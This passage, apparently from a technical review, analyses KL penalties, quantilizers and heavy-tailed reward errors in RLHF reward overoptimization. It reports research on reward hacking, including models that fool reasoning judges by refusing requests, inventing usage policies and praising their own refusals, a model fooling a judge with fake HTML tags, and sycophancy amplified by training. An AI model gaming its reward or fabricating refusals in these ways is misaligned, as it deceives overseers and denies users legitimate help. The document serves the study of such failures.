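Reinforcement learning uses up KL much faster. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and both improving the answers and spoiling them took more nats. Gao and colleagues explain that KL is a poor way to compare methods. A model can change its wording in ways that affect neither reward, which adds KL without adding optimization. A tiny, well-aimed change can also alter behavior a lot while adding very little KL. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement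 learning reached a higher peak gold score.

A KL budget that works for one optimization method may therefore be far too loose for another. This is a problem for mild optimization, because designers want a single limit that holds however the system optimizes.

### A penalty that works like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, at several strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and the penalized runs ended closer to that point. Stopping training sooner without a penalty could have produced the same gold score.

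The tilted distribution has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy with the same KL divergence, and the penalized runs earned more proxy reward at a given divergence than unpenalized runs. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training. PPO itself also limits how far each update can move the model from a recent version of itself, which slows the drift from the original model. The researchers don't know why this limit seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty does.

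These results support the argument's third premise, that moderate pressure on a reward for behavior gives good results and extreme pressure gives bad ones. They are less encouraging about finding the moderate range, since Gao and colleagues could see the peak only by checking against a gold model.

The curves don't show why the gold score falls. Independent, normally distributed errors would slow the gains but never reverse them, so some other kind of error must be responsible. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that reward models inaccurately score answers unlike those they were trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. In other experiments, the researchers had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have wanted short ones.

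### The same peak without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summaries beat human ones.

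Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these results well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fit about as well. Under the weakest penalties, the models performed best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data. The smallest model started to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest, trained with a method called IPO, showed little or no decline.

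Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little a set of comparisons constrains the model. Suppose people compare only two answers, A and B, and prefer each of them once. Any model that treats A and B equally then minimizes the DPO loss, even one that puts all its probability on an answer C that nobody has rated. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved a lot of probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

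### A ceiling set by the data

A later study found a plateau instead of a decline, mostly because it asked a different question. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, wanted to know how much true reward a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer is that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

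When the KL budget is the tighter limit, this is the square-root law from the earlier bell curve example. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't help anyone find an answer better than the best of those. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 2M draws improves only as the square root of ln 2M. In the pure formula, doubling the ceiling requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

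The researchers tested the data limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, which is too close to determine the exact shape. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

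For each amount of data, Aouad and colleagues tried best-of-*n* with *n* up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. They did the same with samples reweighted to imitate the tilted distribution. This leaves out anything after the peak, so the experiments don't show that the gold score stays level under extra pressure. They also didn't train any policies by reinforcement learning.

Their proof also assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, which rules out a decline. The expected proxy and gold rewards are then always equal, so a larger KL budget can't lower either one. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from reward models that fall short of this ideal. Better use of the same data might turn the peak into a plateau, but the plateau would still be low if the data were limited.

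Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. This is one of the few principled rules for setting the pressure, but it gives only the rate of growth, so a developer would still have to find the right constant.

### When the gold judge is fooled too

Gao and colleagues expected their curves to break down if models became able to actively manipulate the reward model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They repeated the gold-model setup with newer systems, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and training smaller language models to imitate its scores.

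Some of the smaller judges scored answers immediately. Models trained against them showed the familiar pattern, in which the proxy score rises and the gold score eventually falls. Other judges reasoned in writing before scoring. Models trained against those earned very high gold scores, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the scores were misleading.

The models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment praising the refusal. This fooled both the gold judge and GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark. On that benchmark, a model with only 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

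A gold score that never falls can therefore mean that the answers are good or that the gold judge also overrates them. Erdil and Fernandez raised a similar concern in 2022, noting that people can easily misjudge whether a plan is good. Liu and colleagues left out the KL penalty by default because they hadn't seen it improve performance.

### Where the penalty does help

The KL penalty looks more effective in other experiments. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares training with no restraint, with a KL penalty, and with the paper's own method, gradient regularization. This method steers training toward places where small changes to the model barely affect the reward. The idea is that a sharp peak in the proxy is often an error. The first row of the table gives win rates against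 reference answers, and the others give accuracy on school math problems.

| Source of the reward | Model size | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on preferences | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rules that check the answer | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules that check the answer | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
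| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The penalty helped when the reward came from another model and was useless or harmful when simple rules checked the answer. The model in the bottom row solved 37.5% of the problems before training, and training without the penalty nearly destroyed that ability. In the same kind of test, the smaller model fooled the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, even though the judge had the correct answer. The results for the larger model seem to come from single runs, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

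These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a penalty is only a form of early stopping. In the preference experiment, the researchers stopped every run early, and the penalty still did better by more than 8 percentage points. Gao and colleagues may have been right that their result depended on their settings.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. In theory, this should work like a single run with a weaker penalty, as with the repeated rounds of tilting described earlier. But when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, resets beat every fixed penalty they tried. Resets also clearly beat a fixed penalty with two of three other models, but did slightly worse with the third, with a win rate of 82.0% against 82.5%. They found that the reward model became more accurate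 as training settled after each reset. The result can therefore depend on the route training takes as well as the distribution it is supposed to reach.

### What developers do now

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards is now a standard way to train reasoning models and agents. A program checks whether a math answer is right or whether code passes its tests, so training doesn't need a reward model. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, originally included a KL penalty, weighted by β. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a typical value for β and treats β = 1 as a stress test.

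Even β = 0.04 is a weak restraint. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the tilted formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^25, or about 72 billion. At β = 1, it would multiply them by only about 2.7.

Many training recipes now have no KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it in 2025, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to use tools while it reasons, sets the KL coefficient to zero. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) also trains without a penalty, using separate experts for search, database queries and reasoning.

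Those experts still have a limit on each update. Training stops encouraging a change once a token's probability has risen by 28% or fallen by 20% since the model last generated a batch of answers. But each new batch resets the baseline, so the limit restricts how fast the model drifts, not how far. Ten increases of 28% in a row would make a token almost 12 times as likely.

Some developers keep the penalty for only part of training. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model to reason without human-written examples. They used a KL penalty in the first stage to keep training stable. They then retrained the original model on shortened versions of its best solutions. For the next stage, they dropped the penalty because they thought it would needlessly restrict exploration.

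Dropping the penalty makes it more important that the reward is hard to exploit. DeepSeek chose such a reward when it trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company used rules to check accuracy and format, and avoided neural reward models because it had found that they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training.

Rules can still go wrong in milder ways. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained without restraint concentrated on the easy points for formatting and got fewer answers right. After step 250, another model's accuracy kept rising on the easiest math problems, from 87.0% to 87.9%, but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest ones.

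This pattern counts against the argument's fifth premise, that moderate pressure is enough for what people want from AI. Where developers trust the reward, they have mostly chosen more pressure. But their choice is weak evidence about fragile values, because nobody has a program that can check whether an outcome is good the way one can check a sum.

KL divergence also has a newer role in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten expert models for different subjects, then training a single student to minimize its KL divergence from those experts on answers the student generates. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes this kind of distillation as part of the standard recipe. The formula looks like a KL penalty, but it pulls the student toward models that reward training has already changed. A small divergence here means that the student resembles its teachers, which may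 be far from the model they started as.

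## What does staying near the prior guarantee, and when does the guarantee fail?

Staying near the prior can guarantee that outcomes that are rare under the prior stay rare, but only if the limit applies to each outcome separately. A KL budget limits an average, so it guarantees much less. When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the prior, without gaining any real value.

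These results assume that designers can trust the prior's probabilities. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this trust may be misplaced when the prior is learned by imitation.

### What a quantilizer guarantees

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilizers with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. Suppose there are 1,000 apples and the rotten one looks the best. Someone who always takes the best-looking apple gets the rotten one every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks at random from the ten best-looking apples, so it gets the rotten one a tenth of the time. This is only 100 times the one-in-1,000 risk of picking at random from the whole heap.

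A quantilizer keeps only the top fraction *q* of actions, ranked by proxy reward, and multiplies the probability of each by at most 1/*q*. An event with probability *p* under the prior therefore has a probability of at most *p*/*q*, however wrong the proxy reward is.

Taylor's bound on expected harm follows in the same way, but only if we count harms without subtracting benefits. Suppose 1% of the prior's actions have a hidden harm of 1,000 and another 1% have a hidden benefit of 1,000, so the prior's average hidden effect is zero. If the proxy ranks the harmful actions highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 always chooses one of them and causes a harm of 1,000 each time. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation of the prior has any guarantee.

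Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same cap on probability ratios has a higher expected proxy reward. *When to use quantilization* points out that the guarantee doesn't extend to an agent that adds the logarithm of the prior probability to its reward and then searches for the single best action. That agent may always choose one action that is very unlikely under the prior, and that action may be terrible. This is another reason to treat sampling from a tilted distribution and searching for its peak as different methods.

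Carey compared quantilizers with imitators and reward maximizers in three simulated tasks. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers avoided the worst failures and earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. But only the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 on the hopping task clearly beat imitation, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

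### What a KL budget guarantees

Suppose a disaster has probability *p* under the prior, and a policy with a KL budget of *K* nats raises it to *Q*. The cheapest way to do this is to multiply the probability of every disastrous outcome by one factor and that of every other outcome by another. The budget must at least cover the cost:

*K* ≥ *Q* ln(*Q*/*p*) + (1 − *Q*) ln((1 − *Q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The terms without *p* are *Q* ln *Q* + (1 − *Q*) ln(1 − *Q*), which is never below −ln 2. The terms with *p* add up to at least *Q* ln(1/*p*). So *K* ≥ *Q* ln(1/*p*) − ln 2, or

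*Q* ≤ (*K* + ln 2) / ln(1/*p*).

If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the prior, ln(1/*p*) is 13.8. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and keeps the disaster's probability at or below one in 10,000. For an unrestricted policy with the same 4.6 nats, the formula gives an upper bound of (4.6 + 0.69)/13.8, or about 38%. Some policy can reach 38%, so a better proof wouldn't lower this bound.

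The gap arises because the quantilizer caps every probability ratio at 100, while KL divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios. A policy that raises the disaster's probability to 38% makes it about 380,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 12.9, and it has a weight of only 38% in the average. The policy's other outputs become less likely, which lowers the average a little further.

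Designers would have to cut the budget to about 0.0004 nats to keep the probability of this disaster below one in 10,000 with a KL limit alone. A budget that small would let a fair coin move only to about 51% heads.

KL divergence belongs to a family called the Rényi divergences, which differ in how much weight they give to large ratios. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use this family to study reward training. A quantilizer whose ratios are all 100 or 0 scores 4.6 on every member of the family. But the same limit of 4.6 gives very different protection depending on which divergence it applies to:

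| Quantity limited to 4.6 | Highest possible chance of the one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|
| Average of the logarithm of the ratio (KL divergence) | 38% |
| Logarithm of the average ratio (Rényi divergence of order 2) | 1% |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio (Rényi divergence of order infinity) | 0.01% |

Best-of-*n* sampling also can't make any outcome more than *n* times as likely as it is under the prior, because it draws only *n* samples. Best-of-100 therefore keeps the probability of the disaster at or below one in 10,000, just as the quantilizer does.

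The 38% is a worst case. Optimization pushes a policy toward disaster only if the proxy reward favors it, so the danger depends on the proxy's errors.

### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. It analyzes what happens to *V* when a policy optimizes *U* under a KL penalty.

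If *U* is light-tailed under the prior, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain in expected reward, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The earlier bell curve example, where the gain was √(2·KL), is a special case.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value. As the KL penalty loosens, the expected true value grows without limit, provided that *V* has no upper limit. For bell curves the reason is simple. The tilt multiplies the prior by

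exp(λ(*V* + *X*)) = exp(λ*V*) · exp(λ*X*),

so it shifts the distribution of *V* exactly as if the reward had no error. The error only uses up some of the divergence. If *V* and *X* each follow a standard bell curve, a budget of *K* nats raises the true value by √*K*, compared with √(2*K*) for a perfect reward.

The guarantee fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, some policy has an expected reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the prior as small as you like. They extend this result to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text. If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed but the true value is light-tailed, such policies can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while their true value ends up no better than the prior's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

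To see how little divergence it takes, suppose that under the prior the error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*², for any *t* above 1. Its average is 2, and it exceeds one million with a probability of one in a trillion. Now raise that probability to one in 10,000, leaving the relative chances of outcomes on each side of one million unchanged. The KL divergence is about

0.0001 × ln(100,000,000) − 0.0001 ≈ 0.0017 nats.

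Errors above one million average two million in this distribution, so the change adds about 0.0001 × 2,000,000 = 200 to the expected reward. If the errors followed a standard bell curve, a change of the same 0.0017 nats could add only about 0.06.

Larger errors require even less KL divergence. Giving errors above a trillion a chance of one in ten billion also adds about 200, with a divergence of about three billionths of a nat. A stronger KL penalty therefore can't fix the problem. At any β, a policy can increase reward with almost no penalty, so the objective has no maximum. The tilted distribution doesn't exist either, because its normalizing sum Z is infinite.

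"Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that it necessarily does harm. In the example, 9,999 outputs in 10,000 are much like ordinary draws from the prior, and if the error is independent of the true value, the remaining one is also of average quality. For a chatbot, that might only waste effort, but it would be much worse for a system whose largest scoring errors tend to come with serious harm.

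A quantilizer limits how inflated the reward gets in this example, but it may still achieve nothing useful. With *q* = 0.01, it chooses among outcomes with errors above 10, which average 20. Kwa and colleagues also study an optimizer that picks at random among outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer essentially does. They assume that the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the expected true value returns to the prior's average, because an extreme score is nearly always due to an extreme error. If the tails are light enough, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

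A quantilizer with a very small *q* may therefore take on more risk than the prior for no extra benefit. The cap on probability ratios still holds, but it only limits how bad the results can be.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion, by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, a more realistic prior. The scores of the Llama texts roughly followed a bell curve, as did the smaller model's scores of random tokens. Starling's scores of random tokens were ambiguous.

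Random samples contain few extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored very highly. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in average reward, but the sequence is so improbable that the policy's KL divergence from the Llama model would be 13.35 nats. Selecting high-scoring ordinary texts would gain far more reward for the same divergence.

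These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a threat to these two models. But Kwa and colleagues couldn't search every possible text, and a light-tailed score suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. Future reward sources may have heavy tails, which are common elsewhere, for example in financial returns.

The theorem about heavy tails also shows only that bad policies exist, and training might not find them. An algorithm that learns from random samples would need about a trillion samples to draw one of the million-point errors in the example. A system that could find such an error by reasoning wouldn't need that many.

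Light tails may not be enough either, because the errors may depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence most likely explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

They give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. The true value follows a standard bell curve. The proxy is exactly right when the true value is above 1 or below −1, but very noisy in between. Outcomes with extremely high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy range, so their true value rarely exceeds 1, and selecting for even higher scores stops helping.

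Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Objectives with a ceiling

Classifier guidance avoids the heavy-tail problem because its reward can't exceed zero. The tilted distribution always exists, and its probability ratios often have a useful cap.

Suppose that one in 1,000 pictures from the prior has a "corgi" probability of at least 99%. At *w* = 10, those pictures contribute at least 0.001 × 0.99^10, or about 0.0009, to the normalizing sum Z. No picture's weight can exceed its prior probability, so after dividing by Z, no picture is more than about 1,100 times as likely as under the prior. If one in a million pictures from the prior is grotesque, at most about 0.1% of pictures from the tilted distribution are. At *w* = 100, the limit on how much more likely a picture can become rises only to about 2,700 times.

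The exact target of classifier guidance therefore behaves much like a quantilizer, with *q* set by how common good matches are under the prior. The cap is much looser when almost no picture from the prior satisfies the request. It also applies only to the exact target, which real samplers do not match exactly.

Classifier-free guidance isn't guaranteed to have this ceiling, because its reward is the difference between two predictions that may be inconsistent with each other. In the earlier two-hump example from Pfrommer and colleagues, that difference grows without limit as samples move outward, which is why the tilted humps ended up near 30 at *w* = 10.

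For language models, a pass-or-fail reward has a similar effect. If 10% of the prior's answers pass a test, the tilted distribution can't make any answer more than ten times as likely, however small β is. Answers that cheat on the test become more common, but only in the same proportion as honest answers that pass. The protection is weaker on hard problems, because if honest solutions are as rare as cheating ones, cheating could make up half of the passing answers.

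A learned reward model may have no ceiling, so good behavior in a classifier-guided image generator is poor evidence that a KL-penalized language model is safe. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) notes that even when rewards are bounded between 0 and R, a KL penalty caps the ratio of an output's new probability to its prior probability only at about exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.04, that cap is the earlier factor of 72 billion. Matching a quantilizer's cap of 100 would take a β of about 0.22.

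Designers could clip the reward to impose a ceiling, but clipping can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward, profit, is itself heavy-tailed. Clipping would remove the agent's incentive to account for the size of its largest gains and losses.

### Replacing the KL penalty

The best-studied alternative is a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which is the policy's average probability ratio minus 1. It averages the ratios themselves instead of their logarithms, so extreme ratios raise it far more than they raise KL divergence. The change in the heavy-tailed example has a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of at most 99.

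Huang and colleagues favor this penalty because it controls how far a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. If the typical (root-mean-square) error under the prior is ε, the average size of the error under the new policy is at most

ε × √(1 + chi-squared divergence).

With ε = 0.1 and a divergence of 99, the average error can be no more than 1. KL divergence gives no comparable limit.

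Adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty requires changing only one line of DPO. With rewards between 0 and R, the combined penalty caps the ratio of the trained model's probability to the prior's at 1 + R/β for every output. For R = 1 and β = 0.04, the cap is 26, compared with 72 billion under the KL penalty alone.

One of their examples compares the KL penalty alone with the combined penalty. A policy chooses among four actions. Under the prior, it has a 50% chance of taking a safe action worth 0.5, a 5% chance of taking an excellent action worth 1, and 5% and 40% chances of taking two worthless actions. The preference data include neither of the 5% actions, and the reward model swaps their values. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalized optimum takes the overrated worthless action 94% of the time and has a true value of 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the prior. With the combined penalty, the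 policy takes that action 26% of the time and has a true value of 0.36. With the KL penalty alone, even the best choice of β gives a true value of only 0.34.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the chi-squared divergence into a guarantee about true reward. Let *c* be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the prior, and measure gains in standard deviations. They prove that

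true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *c*²) × chi-squared divergence)) / *c*.

If the proxy and true reward have a correlation of 0.9, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8 mean that the true reward must rise by at least 0.40 standard deviations. Unlike the quantilizer's bound, this bound can guarantee an improvement, but designers have to know the correlation. Both rewards also need a finite standard deviation, and the heavy-tailed example has an infinite one.

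Laidlaw and colleagues also trained language models in a gold-model setup like that of Gao and colleagues. At the best strength for each penalty, the median true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. It was 16.37 before training and 9.16 after training with no penalty. Using a penalty mattered much more than which one they used, since the difference between the two was smaller than the usual variation between KL-penalized runs.

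Zhang and colleagues prove that limits on Rényi divergences of order above 1 keep the expected reward finite for many heavy-tailed rewards where a KL limit does not. Their proof covers tails that shrink like the exponential of a power of *t*, such as exp(−√*t*), but not the even heavier 1/*t*² tail. In their experiments, which included artificial heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on reward models using chosen tokens, higher-order penalties reduced the inflated scores and kept proxy and true reward closer together than KL did.

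Other replacements can be worse than KL. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) studies a broad class of penalties that includes total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. Under a total variation limit of 0.01, a policy could give a 1% chance to a disaster that is impossible under the prior. A finite KL divergence would prevent this because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, any outcome that is impossible under the prior stays impossible under the policy.

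*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar answers. Policies trained on this reward did not need a KL penalty, whereas policies trained on the ordinary proxy did much worse without one. For image generators, *GARDO* (2025) applies its penalty selectively, on the grounds that a proxy causes reward hacking only where it ranks a worse picture above a better one.

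These alternatives have so far had little effect on standard practice. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF systems still use a KL penalty as of 2026, and other penalties have tended to appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that quantilizers are not a worthwhile safety measure because they would restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where its reward is sound.

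## Can the prior protect values that the objective leaves out?

A prior can protect a value that the objective leaves out, but usually only up to some level of pressure. That level depends on how the missing value varies with what the objective rewards. If the two are unrelated under the prior, the missing value survives even strong pressure, but if they conflict, it will be lost once the pressure is high enough.

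### What full optimization does to a missing value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of Russell's warning about omitted variables. Their model has no prior, and it makes these assumptions:

- People care about several attributes of the world, and more of any one is better if the others stay the same.
- The objective covers only some of these attributes, and it rises with each one it covers.
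- Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The system keeps the same objective forever and pursues it as far as possible.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could still raise its score by lowering that attribute a little and spending the freed resources on something the objective covers, so the state would not be final.

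Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and they want the highest total score across the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with a score of 5 on each. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement quality, and scores can't go below zero, full optimization gives about 7.1 on each of those two and zero on the others, for a total of about 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their version, the total rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever pair of attributes they rewarded.

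They also proved that, under some further conditions, the result can be as bad as you like if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, replies that floors are sometimes high enough to make full optimization worthwhile. In one of Neth's examples, the value of the world is happiness plus beauty, but the objective covers only happiness. Full optimization ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than starting with 3 units of each but better than starting with 2 of each. Neth therefore suggests a more direct test. Full optimization makes things worse if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every possible world with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Human health probably meets this test.

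An objective that includes everything people value can still be dangerous if it weighs the tradeoffs differently than they do. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such objectives in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, using the example of a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some of these objectives are highest when the agent gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist but don't address how likely training is to produce one.

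All these results concern optimization without limit, where a prior can't help unless it rules out the bad outcome completely. They don't show what happens at lower pressure.

### How long the prior holds

Suppose each outcome has two features, and each follows a standard bell curve under the prior. Their correlation is −0.5, so an outcome one unit higher on the first feature is, on average, half a unit lower on the second. The objective rewards only the first feature, but people also care about the second, and a value below −3 on the second means ruin.

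As in the earlier bell curve example, the tilt raises the average of the first feature by λ and produces a KL divergence of λ²/2 nats from the prior. It also lowers the average of the second feature by λ/2.

| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Average of the rewarded feature | Average of the other feature | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2.3% |
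| 4 | 8 | 4 | −2 | 16% |
| 8 | 32 | 8 | −4 | 84% |

If the features are independent, the chance of ruin stays at 0.1% for every λ. With a correlation of +0.5, it falls as λ rises. With a weak negative correlation of −0.1, it reaches 50% only at λ = 30. With a correlation of −0.5, it reaches 50% at λ = 6.

The prior helps because the tilt depends only on the first feature, so outcomes with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the prior. An optimized policy therefore picks high-scoring outcomes whose second feature is typical of outcomes that score that well. A search for the highest score alone does not favor those over bizarre ones. In this sense the prior contains information about values that the objective leaves out.

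Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system could avoid the damage by holding every omitted attribute constant, but they acknowledge that this is hard when the attributes are numerous and unknown. When the features are independent, a KL penalty has a similar effect without requiring a list of the omitted attributes, because it leaves the distribution of the omitted feature unchanged.

That protection is only as good as the prior's information about high-scoring outcomes. In the example, about one ordinary outcome in 44 scores above 2 on the first feature, but only one in 1.6 quadrillion scores above 8. No training set contains outcomes that rare, so a learned prior would have to extrapolate.

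Features that are unrelated in ordinary cases can also compete in extreme ones. Among people who work between 4 and 10 hours a day, hours of work may be only weakly related to hours of sleep. But someone who works 22 hours a day can't sleep for more than 2. A prior learned from ordinary workdays might not reflect this conflict.

The prior can also help when an objective assigns a badly wrong value to one rare outcome. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two railway switches. People give the four settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. The agent's objective has the same values for the first three but assigns the crash a 1. Suppose human controllers choose the first three settings 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and cause a crash once in a million. If their behavior is the prior, a tilt of λ = 10 raises the average true value from 0.74 to 0.88, with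 a crash only once in 200,000 choices. At λ = 50 the average is 0.90 and the chance of a crash is 0.03%. At λ = 200 the agent nearly always causes a crash.

With a prior that makes all four settings equally likely, the chance of a crash is already 70% at λ = 10. The objective is the same in both cases, so the human prior accounts for the whole difference.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a rule that covers both examples. For any behavior *g* that the reward doesn't mention,

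change in the average of *g* = Cov(*g*, exp(λ*r*)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance under the prior and Z is the usual normalizing sum. At low pressure this is about λ × Cov(*g*, *r*). Designers who can measure *g* can therefore use ordinary samples to predict which way it will start to move.

Shapira and colleagues tested such a prediction on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The sycophantic answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As *n* grew, best-of-*n* sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. The prediction can fail at higher optimization pressure, because a few bad answers with extremely high scores can reverse the trend.

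### Unrewarded qualities in image generators

Several recent experiments train an image generator on one reward and measure qualities that the reward leaves out. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) tested three rewards, for composing scenes correctly, drawing legible text, and scoring well on a model of human preferences. Without a KL penalty, the first two made image quality markedly worse. The third didn't harm quality, probably because the reward overlapped with the quality measures, but the pictures lost most of their variety. A well-tuned penalty prevented both kinds of damage, and the gains on the tasks were similar to those without it.

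The researchers tuned the penalty to keep the KL divergence small and nearly constant during training. This is encouraging for mild optimization because engineers can monitor divergence without knowing which qualities are at risk, though they still have to decide how small to keep it.

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) compared released versions of Flow-GRPO trained with and without the penalty, prompt by prompt. The success rate fell by more than 10 percentage points on ten prompts without the penalty and on one with it. For "a white sandwich", the original model succeeded 28% of the time. Training with the penalty raised this to 84%, while training without it lowered it to 3%.

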